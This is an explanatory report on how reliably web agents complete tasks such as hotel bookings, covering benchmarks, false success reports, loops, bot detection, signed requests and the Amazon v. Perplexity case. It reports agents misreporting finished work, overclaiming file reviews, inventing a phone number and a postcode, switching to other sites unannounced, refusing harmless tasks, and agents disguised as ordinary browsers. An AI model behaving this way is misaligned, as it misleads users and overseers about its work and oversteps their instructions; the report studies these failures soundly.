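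To see whether agents have become more reliable over time, Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA, a set of research questions, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents handled technical faults such as timeouts well, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could change the outcome. Their measure of consistency averages (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so it has to be read alongside the success rate.

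### Office work in the browser

Newer models come close to full reliability when the task is clear and the software works normally. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. In each task, the agent gets a short brief and one or more files to edit. It sees only screenshots and acts only through clicks and keystrokes, without an accessibility tree or direct access to the files. Most tasks allow 120 turns. A program then checks the saved files item by item against fixed rules and gives partial credit. In a sample task, the agent must enter a missing total in a spreadsheet, save the file and leave the other cells unchanged.

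GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Most of the lost points came from two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and the other three scored at least 99.5%. These are averages of partial scores, not shares of tasks completed, but with averages so close to 100%, the agents could rarely have succeeded on one run and failed on the next. The company tried several ways of making the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that distinguished the top models by browser skill.

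The company then repeated the tasks without a browser, giving the models the files directly and a tool for running code. Even the top models, which operate a browser almost perfectly, scored 2 to 3 points higher this way, at a third to a half of the cost. The cost per attempt fell from 17 cents to 8.7 cents for Terra and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Opus. On a separate set of longer banking tasks, using code reduced Terra's costs by about 80%. However, this method requires files that a program can open, and a small hotel's booking page may not provide them.

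The agents' reports were much less reliable than their work. Each model had instructions to finish once it believed the work was complete. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. Many of the errors came from misreading values on the screen, so the agent may have had no sign that anything was wrong.

Repeating the work could fix only some of the losses. For four models, including Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt. The rest were on items that it got right at least once, so a retry could in principle fix them. But the user would have to know that something was wrong and which attempt to trust, and the agent's report would rarely help with either.

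### False reports of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent says it has completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. The term does not imply that the agent meant to deceive. It may have misread a price or accepted a misleading message.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* introduces BreakingWeb, a benchmark that runs each of 519 tasks twice, once on a normal site and once with an added complication, such as a decoy item, a temporary error or a false "Saved" message. A program then checks the site's stored data. The complications lowered the pass rates of six agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points. In 75% of the failures the researchers classified, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. In another 18%, it made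 the required changes but also altered something it should have left alone.

In one task, an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an online purchase. It submitted the return and received a success message, but the server had recorded nothing. The agent stopped at step five without checking the order's status. Agents failed 70% of the runs with this kind of false confirmation. The failure rates do not carry over to an ordinary booking, because real sites should produce such messages far less often and newer models have replaced the ones tested. But the results do show that these agents often accepted a success message without checking further. *StressWeb* (2026) also found that altered pages made web agents overconfident, so that they claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

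False reports are also common when nobody has tampered with the software. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (*CURA*, 2026) tested an agent on 361 desktop tasks. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026) asked coding agents to review sets of files, then compared the agents' reports with the files the agents had opened.

| Test | Cases counted | Share with a false or misleading report |
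|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (Artificial Analysis) | Finished attempts that lost points | 87% |
| Desktop tasks (Kumar and colleagues) | Failed runs | 90% |
| Personal-app tasks (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*) | Failures by agents that signal completion | 75.8% |
| File reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | Reviews that left files unopened | 80.4% |

In the file reviews, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

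An agent's claim of success is still some evidence that it succeeded. In the desktop test, 267 of 331 such claims were correct. But the agent claimed success at the end of almost every run, and it did not end any of the 71 failed runs by reporting failure. Asking the agent how confident it is helps only somewhat. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than earlier models' did, but on GAIA it has become no better at distinguishing right results from wrong ones.

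Sometimes the harness, rather than the model, produces the false report. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

A second model can check an agent's work, but it needs evidence other than the agent's own message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that AI judges tend to treat a confident closing statement as proof of completion. WebJudge avoids this error by ignoring the agent's final message.

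### Checking the result afterwards

In the hotel example, the quickest check is to read the details on the confirmation page. A success banner on its own is weak evidence. A confirmation email with a booking number is better, because it comes from the hotel's booking system and not from the agent. The strongest check is to reopen the reservation from the user's account or with the booking number and compare each detail with the original request. A list of all the user's reservations can also reveal a duplicate, which a receipt for the correct booking would not. The card statement shows what the hotel charged, but it may arrive days later, or after the stay begins if the guest pays on arrival.

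These checks take time. In BreakingWeb, people took a median of 76 seconds to do a task for the first time on a normal site, and 32 seconds to repeat it. Suppose an agent makes 100 bookings, gets ten wrong and reports nine of those ten as successful. The user receives 99 reports of success and cannot tell which nine are false without checking them all. At 30 seconds each, the checks take about 50 minutes. For short tasks, checking can use up much of the time the agent saved.

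The agent can do part of the checking by reloading the stored record before it stops, as *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* suggests. This would catch a booking that the server never saved, but it is less likely to catch a misread total, since a model that misreads a figure once may misread it again. A program that compares the stored price with the €600 limit would be a better safeguard.

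If the result is unclear, the check has to come before any retry, or the user could pay for two rooms. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent restored to an earlier point in a run can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. The refundable rate gives the user some protection, because they can cancel without charge if they find a mistake before the cancellation deadline. With a non-refundable rate, the user would have to check the details before the agent presses the final button.

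## Why agents stall through their own errors

An agent stalls when it stops, loops or hands back control before the task is done. The website causes some stalls, for example by showing a CAPTCHA or requiring a code sent to a phone. In others, the site would have let the agent continue, but the agent misread a control, clicked just outside it, repeated an action that did nothing, gave up, or stopped before clicking the last button. The user in the hotel example ends up without a room either way, but each cause needs a different fix.

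### ClawBench

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites. The tasks include ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs, and nearly all would change something on the site. To keep agents from placing real orders, a person first completed each task and identified the final request, the message the browser sends to the site's server when the user presses a button such as "Place order". When an agent triggers that request, the test software copies its contents and blocks it. Everything before that point happens on the real site, with its forms, logins and bot checks.

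The team excluded tasks that require a code sent by phone or a government ID, and tasks whose side effects it could not contain by blocking one request. Each agent had 30 minutes and a folder of details about a fictional user, including an address, a CV and an email login. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each run as a pass or a fail by comparing it with the person's run. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 93.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's.

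An agent normally passes by attempting the final step with the right details, but it can also pass if it did everything correctly up to a permitted barrier, such as a phone check. This second route matters because the eight models' scores add up to 215 passes, while the software captured a final request in only 111 of the 1,224 runs. For tasks that need a working payment card, the filter contains a pattern that never matches, so the verdict depends on the judge's reading of the record.

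Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 33.3%. All eight models failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks, and no task was solved by all eight. On travel tasks, the closest to the hotel example, the best models reached 30.8%. A person typically needed less than four and a half minutes per task.

### How much the harness explains

All eight models used the same harness, OpenClaw, so the scores measure how each model performs in that software. The team has since run several models on the same tasks in another harness, Hermes. Ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench*, a copy of the project's page from May 2026, lists the results.

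| Model | Passed with OpenClaw | Passed with Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not listed | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | not listed |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | not listed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | not listed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | not listed |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | not listed |

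With Hermes, Sonnet's failures fell from 102 tasks to 66 and GPT-5.4's from 143 to 114. The harness could therefore account for about a third of Sonnet's original failures and a fifth of GPT-5.4's. These shares are rough because live sites change between tests and chance can affect a single run of each task. Still, all three models that ran in both harnesses improved, and Sonnet's often-quoted 33.3% is well below what it could do a few weeks later. The models still failed a large part of the benchmark, with even Opus 4.6 failing 59 tasks.

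Scores on a newer set of 130 tasks depend heavily on the scoring rule. A program first checks whether the agent reached the right final request, and a model acting as judge then checks the details in that request. Claude Opus 4.7 leads, having reached the final request in 54.6% of tasks. It scores 44.6% if the judge accepts unclear details and 24.6% if the judge rejects them. An early snapshot in NAIL-Group's *ClawBench* (2026), published by the lab behind the benchmark, gave GLM-5.1 18.5%. The team later adopted the lenient rule, and Ecosyste.ms lists the model at 34.6% under it, although the share of tasks in which the model reached the final request stayed at 48.5%.

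NAIL-Group also reports that GLM-5.1 with OpenClaw reached the final request in none of the 130 tasks. A gap between 48.5% and zero looks more like a broken set-up than a fair comparison of two harnesses. These leaderboards also predate Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models, so they don't include the agents that lead other tests in late 2026.

### Where the runs broke down

Among runs that got started, Sonnet used a median of 64 browser commands when it succeeded and 120 when it failed. For Gemini 3 Flash, the medians were 45 and 74. Too little activity therefore does not explain most of the failures. Zhang and colleagues found agents retrying bot checks, repeatedly requesting the same view of the page, or making repeated attempts to reach the final page. Yet when runs that barely started are included, Sonnet's typical failure took less time than its typical success, 540 seconds against 698.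 Some failed runs ended early, while others continued for a long time without progress.

The models also failed in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went idle in 131 of its 153 runs. GLM-5 hit the time limit in 69, and GPT-5.4 itself ended the run in 85.

For a closer look, the researchers read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs and assigned each one or more causes.

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Bot check | 8 |
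| Stopped before submitting | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Kept repeating actions on a changing page | 3 |
| Entered invented details | 2 |

Bot checks are the most common cause, but they appear in fewer than a third of these runs. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. In one run labeled "wrong version of a product", the agent was asked to order a Big Mac and one 20-piece box of McNuggets. It put a 20-piece box in the cart, but the judge marked this as wrong because it wasn't two boxes of ten, which the instruction had not asked for. The run was still a failure because the agent never completed a valid checkout, but it was given the wrong label.

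### Switches and settings

When an agent fails an ordinary browsing task, the cause may be its own mistake or a problem with access to the site. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2026) largely separates the two by starting agents in accounts that are already signed in and leaving out sites that require a second login factor. Its 200 test cases on 28 live websites include tasks such as rejecting optional cookies, limiting data sharing and ending old login sessions. A browser extension puts each setting into a known position before the run, so many tasks appear twice, once with the switch initially on and once with it off.

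Eight models attempted tasks with and without directions to the right settings page, and all did worse without them. Gemini 3 Pro's completion rate fell only from 84.5% to 82.5%, while that of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 16.5%. A strong model could evidently find its way around most account menus, so directions would have fixed few of its remaining failures.

The agents handled links and standard buttons reliably, but many models failed more than 45% of the tasks that involved a toggle switch, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed half. Unlike a link, a toggle has a different effect depending on its current position. The models tended to click it even when the setting was already correct, which reversed the setting.

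The same error can happen on a hotel's booking form. If the user wants no breakfast and the breakfast option is already off, an agent that clicks it turns it on and adds a charge to the bill. The agent has to check whether the option is on before and after it acts. Gemini 2.5 Flash made a more drastic error on Pinterest, where it deactivated the account instead of signing out.

### The right choice and the wrong click

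An agent can understand the page, choose the correct button and still miss it. An early version of Han's WebFovea agent placed every click at three quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges of the screen. The fault was visible in the click records, where none of 1,312 clicks fell in the right-hand or bottom quarter of the screen. Websites put buttons there too, so the error had to be in the conversion of coordinates.

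To confirm this, Han sent the model a test image with six markers at known positions and compared its answers with the true coordinates. After the correction, the agent missed three targets on a real page by 1 to 5 pixels, down from 122 to 189. In the wider test of 24 tasks, the share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 67% to 4%.

Typing can go wrong in the same way. Keystrokes go to whichever field is active, so a slightly misplaced click sends the text to another field or nowhere. In 15 of 70 development tasks, the model entered the same text at least twice. Han replaced the separate click and typing actions with a single action that finds the field, clears it, types the text and reads back what the field now contains. The harness also never pressed Enter when the model ended its text with a line break, although the model's instructions said it would, and 22% of the typing commands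 relied on this.

The table gives the results of several changes that Han tested on small groups of tasks.

| Change to the harness | Tasks tested | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering to reveal values, with the click correction | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Filling a field in one action, and pressing Enter | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Allowing 80 steps instead of 40 | 8 | 0 to 1 | 4 |
| Telling the model when an action changed nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 |

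The groups are too small to give reliable percentages, and all the tests used one model, Claude Opus 4.6. However, the repairs that let an action reach the page helped, while the warning about failed actions did not.

### Loops

Han's harness records the page before and after every action, including its address, number of elements, text length and scroll position. If nothing has changed, it sends the model a warning. In the ten tasks, the model acknowledged these warnings in its written reasoning but, surprisingly, kept repeating the action. It used all 400 available steps, as it had without the warnings.

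Zhang and colleagues recorded a more extreme loop. Gemini 3 Flash had to set up a meeting poll with four one-hour options on the scheduling site Doodle. It sent the harness a malformed command and received an error message. It then added the word "Inner" to the label of the element it was trying to click, but left the faulty part of the command unchanged. It did this about 108 times, making the label longer each time, and the same error came back on 125 of its 163 turns. It never requested a new view of the page. Qwen 3.5 completed the same poll in 40 turns. It started by going through the calendar week by week, then switched to the month view because this was slow.

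An agent can also repeat an error because the error is in its history. In 15 of 305 runs, Han's model added a stray formatting marker to its replies, and the harness typed the marker into search boxes along with the query. Each reply became part of the next input, so the earlier markers led the model to produce more. In one run it identified the problem but still repeated the marker until it had used all 40 steps. Runs with this fault succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the others. In a replay, a filter that removes the markers before the harness acts fixed all 551 affected steps and changed none of the 7,154 clean ones.

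Because the model did not stop by itself, Han built limits into the harness. For example, it allows two page reloads per task and blocks any more with an explanation. But limits can be too crude. A rule that ended any run after six steps without a change did not help any task succeed, and it cut off one that would have succeeded. Another rule, inherited from the contest's template, ended a run after ten scrolls in a row and stopped an agent that was reading a long table. Han changed it to apply only when the page has also stopped moving.

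### Ending up on the wrong site

Agents can lose track of a requirement while dealing with an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues asked GLM-5 to apply for a flat in Toronto through the property site Zillow. A bot check stopped it on arrival. The agent recognised the check, tried several ways around it, then moved to a different rental site, typed "Toronto downtown" into the search box and went idle. In other runs, an order meant for Uber Eats ended up on DoorDash or SkipTheDishes.

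Changing sites can be sensible if the user only wants a meal, but it is a mistake if the user named the site for a reason. Someone who asks for a booking on the hotel's own website may have a voucher for it, or may want to deal with the hotel directly if plans change. A travel agency could offer the same room at the same price with stricter cancellation terms. An agent that switches without asking has replaced the user's task with an easier one, and it may not say so in its final message.

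On tasks that span several sites, a harness could guard against such losses by keeping the user's requirements in a separate note, which it shows to the model at every step and never summarises. For the hotel, the note would hold the dates, the €600 limit and the refund condition.

### Giving up and refusing

GPT-5.4 attempted unusually little in ClawBench. With OpenClaw, its median run contained four browser commands and no website requests, so in at least half of its runs it never loaded a page. The model scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, so it should have been able to open the sites, even though Online-Mind2Web has shorter tasks and fewer obstacles.

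Some agents may stop early because they refuse the task. Zhang and colleagues report that some agents declined harmless tasks with real consequences because of their safety rules, but they do not say how many. The instructions could have made refusals more likely. They pointed to a folder of passwords and financial details and stated at length that the agent had full permission to use them, which might resemble attempted fraud. GPT-5.4's score roughly quadrupled with Hermes, so its early exits were at least partly due to how the model and OpenClaw worked together.

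On the Doodle task, GPT-5.4 could not select times in the calendar by clicking, so it wrote about a dozen scripts to control the calendar's code directly. When these failed, it told the user that it was blocked and offered to use another scheduling site. This still counts as a failure, but an honest report is more useful to the user than 25 minutes of identical errors.

### Memory of a site and wider training

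*Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (Ianta and Stroulia, 2026) describes OdoBot, a system that gives an agent a memory of the site it is using. OdoBot first records people completing tasks on the site, including each click, URL change and message that the page sends to the server. It then merges matching events from different recordings into a map of the site. During a new task, OdoBot compares what happens in the browser with the map to track its progress, and sends the language model only the part of the page that the next action needs.

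On 45 tasks in Canvas, a system that schools use to run courses, OdoBot used 44% fewer tokens than Agent-E and 80% fewer than WebVoyager's agent. It also completed more tasks than WebVoyager's. First, though, somebody has to demonstrate the tasks and a model has to describe every recorded step, so the approach suits software that an organisation uses daily. It would not help with a small hotel's site that the agent has never seen. A redesign could also break the map, because OdoBot identifies a button partly by its position in the page's code.

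The results from *WebSP-Eval* suggest that smaller models would gain most from such a memory. Directions added only two points to Gemini 3 Pro's score but considerably more to a smaller model's. For the strongest agents, the main benefit may be lower cost.

Training on a wide range of software is meant to help agents handle unfamiliar sites. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, describes three open models with 9, 35 and 397 billion parameters, all based on Qwen 3.5. The first stage of training combined examples of locating a control in a screenshot with more than four million recorded steps across dozens of applications. The second stage used only long tasks whose results a program had checked. In the third, the model attempted desktop and web tasks and learned from its successes and failures.

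That last stage addresses a weakness of training on demonstrations. A skilled demonstrator rarely opens the wrong menu, so a model that only imitates such recordings gets little practice at recovering from that mistake. For tasks that remained unsolved, the team saved the state of the software at each verified milestone and let the agent try different ways of finishing from there. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* reports gains on desktop and web tasks for all three model sizes after the second and third stages. The largest model also outperforms Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, which have over a trillion parameters, on WebArena-Verified. The company ran these tests on its own models, and WebArena's sites are self-hosted copies, so the results are weak evidence of how the agent would perform on a live checkout page.

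### Stopping before "Pay"

In ClawBench, six of the eight models had many failures in which the agent reached the final confirmation but did not submit. Zhang and colleagues call this "last-mile hesitation". If agents really do fill in the whole form and then hold back, changing their instructions might fix the problem without a better model.

The evidence for hesitation is weaker than the category's name implies. The researchers' main example is a run in which Sonnet had to buy two skincare products. It put both in the cart, opened the checkout and began to enter the delivery address, but the record breaks off in the middle of the street name. The agent expressed no doubt about the purchase in its messages. In another run from the same category, the agent had filled in only part of a form for a car advertisement. The researchers also found that final clicks make up a smaller share of the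 actions in failed runs, but this is almost inevitable because a run without a final click usually fails. Some of these agents may have been cautious, but others may have crashed, run out of time or lost track of the task.

A deliberate stop is a failure only under certain instructions. Under the ClawBench prompt, the agent has full authority for every step and may not ask for confirmation, so an agent that stops at the payment button has disobeyed its user. Commercial products such as Google's auto browse and OpenAI's cloud browser often check with the user first. An agent that did the same in ClawBench would fail the task, although a real user could finish the booking with one click.

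Whether an agent is right to stop depends on what the user has approved and what the page shows. Suppose the user told the agent to book any refundable room up to €600 without checking back. If the total is €570 and the terms allow a full refund, the agent is authorized to book, and the user could lose the room if it pauses. If tax has raised the total to €627, the booking exceeds the limit and the agent should stop.

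Whether an agent should pause also depends on the possible loss. If there is a 2% chance that it has misread something, completing a non-refundable €570 booking carries an expected loss of up to €11.40, which is a lot to risk to save the user half a minute of checking. A refundable rate greatly reduces that risk. When the agent does pause, a message with the total, the cancellation terms and the reason for stopping lets the user decide at once, whereas an agent that goes idle on the payment page leaves the user to discover hours later that there is no booking.

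ClawBench's pass-or-fail verdict cannot separate these cases, and an agent that should have stopped sometimes passes. Agents are prompted to stop and explain if a required detail is missing and they cannot reasonably infer it. In a task for the charity Make-A-Wish, Sonnet invented a phone number, and the judge passed the run. In another task, Qwen 3.5 had to use Insurify, a site that serves only the United States, to get car insurance quotes for a user in Toronto. When the form rejected the Canadian postcode, the agent entered 10001, which is in New York, and continued through about 40 screens to the results. Zhang and colleagues present this run as a model of persistence, but the quotes were for an address where the user does not live.

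## How websites block or admit agents

A website can stop an agent from completing a task, such as booking a hotel room, even if the agent reads the page correctly and clicks in the right place. The site may return a block page or an error, or require proof that the visitor is human, such as a CAPTCHA. It may also let the agent read every page but omit information the agent needs to make a decision, such as whether the price includes tax.

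If the site refuses the agent, the agent can tell the user, who can then book in person or pick another hotel. If the site requires proof that the visitor is human, the agent can hand the browser to the user, who can provide it. If the total price is missing, handing over the browser helps little because the user would see the same page. The agent has to look for the tax rate elsewhere, ask the hotel or continue to a later page of the booking.

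### How sites detect automated visitors

The mildest control is robots.txt, a public file in which a site's owner asks automated visitors to avoid certain pages. Software can ignore the request. By November 2025, Amazon's file had a rule against ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches live pages for people using ChatGPT, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025).

Site owners enforce their rules with bot checks. The simplest check reads the user-agent string, a line of text in each request that names the browser or program. Because anyone can enter any name, some sites also check whether the request comes from an internet address that the named company has published. Noqta, a technology vendor, argues that both methods are becoming unreliable because names are easy to forge and agents now run on users' own devices as well as on company servers.

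Many large sites pay a bot-management service to check their visitors. The service uses a visitor's connection, browser and behaviour to estimate how likely the visitor is to be automated. The site then admits the visitor, refuses it or sends a challenge. These checks protect sites against abuse such as password guessing, bulk copying and fraudulent orders. But because they detect automation rather than bad intent, they can also block an agent booking one room for a paying guest.

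### Declared and undeclared agents

A declared agent tells the site that it is automated and who runs it. The site's owner can then contact the operator, admit the agent on conditions or block it by name. An undeclared agent can't be blocked by name, so it may get in where a declared one would be turned away. An agent in the user's own browser can go unnoticed without disguising itself, because it sends the browser's ordinary user-agent string.

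Developers have a commercial reason not to identify their agents to websites. Some vendors sell disguise as a feature, and Browser Use's *Benchmarks* ranks "stealth" browsers by the share of visits that sites allow. If site owners respond with stricter checks, they also block agents that identify themselves and some people.

### A pilot study of merchants' websites

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how sites treat declared agents. The researchers, who work at the company Evolutionairy AI, compared merchants' sites using the same kinds of visitor each time, whereas most web-agent benchmarks compare agents on the same sites. They examined whether an agent could access each site, whether the published terms were enough to decide on a purchase, and what would later prove those terms. They call the study a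 pilot and say it does not validate its own measurements.

| Profile | How it visits | How it identifies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Declared bot | A simple program fetches the pages | A name and a link to its operator |
| Declared headless browser | A browser without a visible window loads the pages | The same name and link, added to the browser's usual string |
| User-present browser | An AI assistant operates a person's ordinary browser, and the person approves each step | The browser's usual string only |

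The declared profiles never tried to get past a barrier. The user-present profile stopped before any login, cart or payment.

On 30 September 2026, the researchers sent both declared profiles to the home pages of 555 sites. The sites belong to merchants that two payment processors publicly name as clients, so large brands are over-represented. Both profiles could read 391 of the home pages (70.5%), and neither could read 105 (18.9%), a count that includes timeouts and other failures. At 76 sites, both profiles received a challenge, a block page or an error instead of the home page.

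The rates varied widely by sector. Neither profile could read 15 of the 35 travel and mobility sites (43%), though that sample is small. In lodging and hospitality, which is closer to the hotel example, neither could read 8.4% of sites. A small hotel's home page is therefore likely to admit a declared agent, but its booking page may have different defences. In a closer study of four large brands, a resort and a hotel both blocked the declared profiles from the pages with their offers.

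These results do not show that sites refused the visitors for declaring what they were. At three of the four brands, the user-present browser opened pages that the declared profiles could not, but its visits differed in other ways too. The team sent no undeclared visitor to the 555 sites for comparison. The name alone cannot explain every refusal either, because both declared profiles gave the same name, yet 25 sites admitted the simple bot and refused the declared browser, while 10 did the opposite. The visitors also had no cryptographic signature and had not registered with any bot-management service, so a site that refused them might admit a well-known agent.

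### Pages that leave the decision open

Access to a merchant's site did not always show an agent whether a purchase would meet the user's requirements. For each of the four brands, the researchers wrote a request with a named product or room, a fixed budget and a refund or cancellation condition, and split it into seven criteria. They marked a criterion "determinate" if the merchant's pages showed whether it was met, "indeterminate" if the pages left it unclear, and "unknown" if the agent could not see the evidence. A clear "no refunds" is determinate, even though it rules out a user who needs a refund. At every brand, at least one criterion involving money was indeterminate or unknown.

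The resort's nightly rate included a mandatory charge, but the page did not show whether tax was extra, so the agent could not calculate the total. It could still reject the offer because the stated cancellation rule did not meet the request. The hotel's site showed a mandatory nightly fee for its default dates but not for the requested ones. The hotel also gave its cancellation terms only in the reservation confirmation, so an agent that needed a refundable room would have had to book before finding out whether the room was refundable.

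A missing tax rate matters most when the price is close to the limit. In the running example, three nights at €190 come to €570, which leaves €30, or about 5% of the price, for anything not included. If the page does not mention tax, the agent cannot tell whether the booking stays under €600. At €150 a night, €150 would be left, and the agent could reasonably continue to the next page.

A hotel can leave this gap without breaking price-disclosure rules. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that since May 2025, US rules have required advertised prices for short-term lodging to show the total, but that total may leave out government charges if the seller discloses them before the customer agrees to pay.

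The team also assessed 330 merchants with online stores, nearly all of them retailers, including some from lists supplied by a commercial partner of Evolutionairy AI. The request was for one item delivered to a New York address, with a budget of the displayed price plus 25%. A program applied fixed rules to an offer page and the merchant's policy pages. It could determine the full total at only 18 merchants. At 178, it found the total undetermined, because of tax at 137 and shipping at 41. At the other 134, the program could not find or read a page it needed, or its rules gave no result.

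The figure of 18 probably understates what a capable agent could work out. If a page said that tax applied but gave no rate, the program counted the total as undetermined, but an agent could look up New York City's sales tax, which is below 9% and well within the 25% margin. When an AI model checked 192 of the program's verdicts on costs, delivery and returns, it agreed with only 62%, and most of the errors made merchants look worse. Only 1.5% of the repeated checks gave a different result the next day, though.

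The researchers also gave each site a readiness score from 0 to 100, based on 20 measures such as whether an agent could identify the offer and its price. If *L* is the weight of the checks that a site passed and *C* is the weight of all the checks with a verdict, then

score = 100 × *L* / *C*

The declared profiles got almost no information from the hotel brand's site. It passed checks worth 7.5% of the total weight and failed checks worth another 7.5%, so it scored 50. With results for every check, its score could have been anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5. The team therefore publishes a range beside each score and ranks a site only if there are results for at least 90% of the total weight and at least 80% of the weight in each of five groups of measures. Of the 330 merchants, 115 met this standard. They averaged about 95 or more in four of the groups, but only 62 to 64 on costs, delivery and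 returns.

Before payment, the agent's own record was the only evidence of the terms displayed by the four brands. If the hotel later denied that the room was refundable, a screenshot saved by the agent would show what the agent reported seeing. An offer signed by the hotel would be stronger evidence, but none of the four sites provided one before purchase. The study did not test whether missing terms or weak evidence lead to more failed bookings or disputes.

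### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed way for an agent to prove who operates it. The current draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), whose authors work at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, and Google. It works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
2. The operator publishes the public key at a standard web address.
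3. Before the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign certain details of the request. An earlier draft, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2025), requires the name of the site, the times when the signature was created and expires, and an identifier for the key.
4. The agent sends the signature with the request, along with a note of where to find the operator's public key.
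5. The site, or a security service in front of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone changed the signed details or signed them with a different private key.
6. The site's owner decides whether to admit the agent.

Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* includes an example request whose signature points to chatgpt.com and expires after one hour. The time limit and the site's name prevent a thief from using a stolen signature after that hour or on another site.

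A valid signature identifies the operator, but it does not prove that a particular user approved the booking. The 2025 draft does not require the signature to cover the contents of a form, such as the dates or the price. The system also suits cloud browsers better than agents in the user's own browser, because a cloud provider can keep the private key on its own servers. A local agent would have to fetch each signature from the provider or store the key on the user's computer, where someone could copy it.

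Companies began using Web Bot Auth before its design was final. OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent, Google is experimenting with signatures, and Cloudflare, Amazon's AWS and Vercel can check them, according to natielimelech-en.pages.dev's *web-bot-auth*. The page gives April 2026 as the deadline for finished specifications, but in September Meunier and Major's text was still a first working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

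Cloudflare has a lot of influence over which automated visitors websites admit. In July 2025 it added signatures to its programme for verified bots and began blocking AI crawlers by default (Crawlbase, 2026). Crawlers collect pages in bulk for a company, whereas an agent carries out tasks for a particular user, such as booking a flight. Cloudflare has a separate category, "signed agents", for software that does such tasks.

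De Valois-Franklin and colleagues report that, for new domains, one large network, which they do not name, now blocks agents by default on pages that show advertising. This rule is more likely to affect a travel-comparison site than a hotel's booking page, which usually carries no advertising.

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signed requests but objects to Cloudflare both judging agents and serving as their main way in. A small developer could sign every request correctly and still depend on a few security companies to recognise its agent. Repeating the merchant study with signed visitors would show how much signatures help.

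### Amazon v. Perplexity

A website's owner may refuse an agent that the user has authorised, even if the owner knows exactly who operates it. The leading US case on this conflict concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional Assistant can shop on Amazon for the user.

In its letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had once agreed to keep shopping agents out of Amazon's store unless the companies reached terms, but had "changed course". Amazon sued on 4 November. It alleged that Comet passed itself off as Google's Chrome browser and that Perplexity had repeatedly refused to identify the agent, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon's complaint accuses Perplexity of trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity had earlier called Amazon's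 legal threats "bullying".

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the part of the CFAA at issue, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the order during the appeal.

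#### The two arguments

Amazon argues that a computer's owner decides who may enter it, even if a customer has given permission. In the earlier case *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Amazon, too, had objected before and after Comet's release. Amazon also argues that Perplexity itself enters the store, because Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, which acts more independently than an ordinary browser. If all of this is correct, Perplexity enters without authorization.

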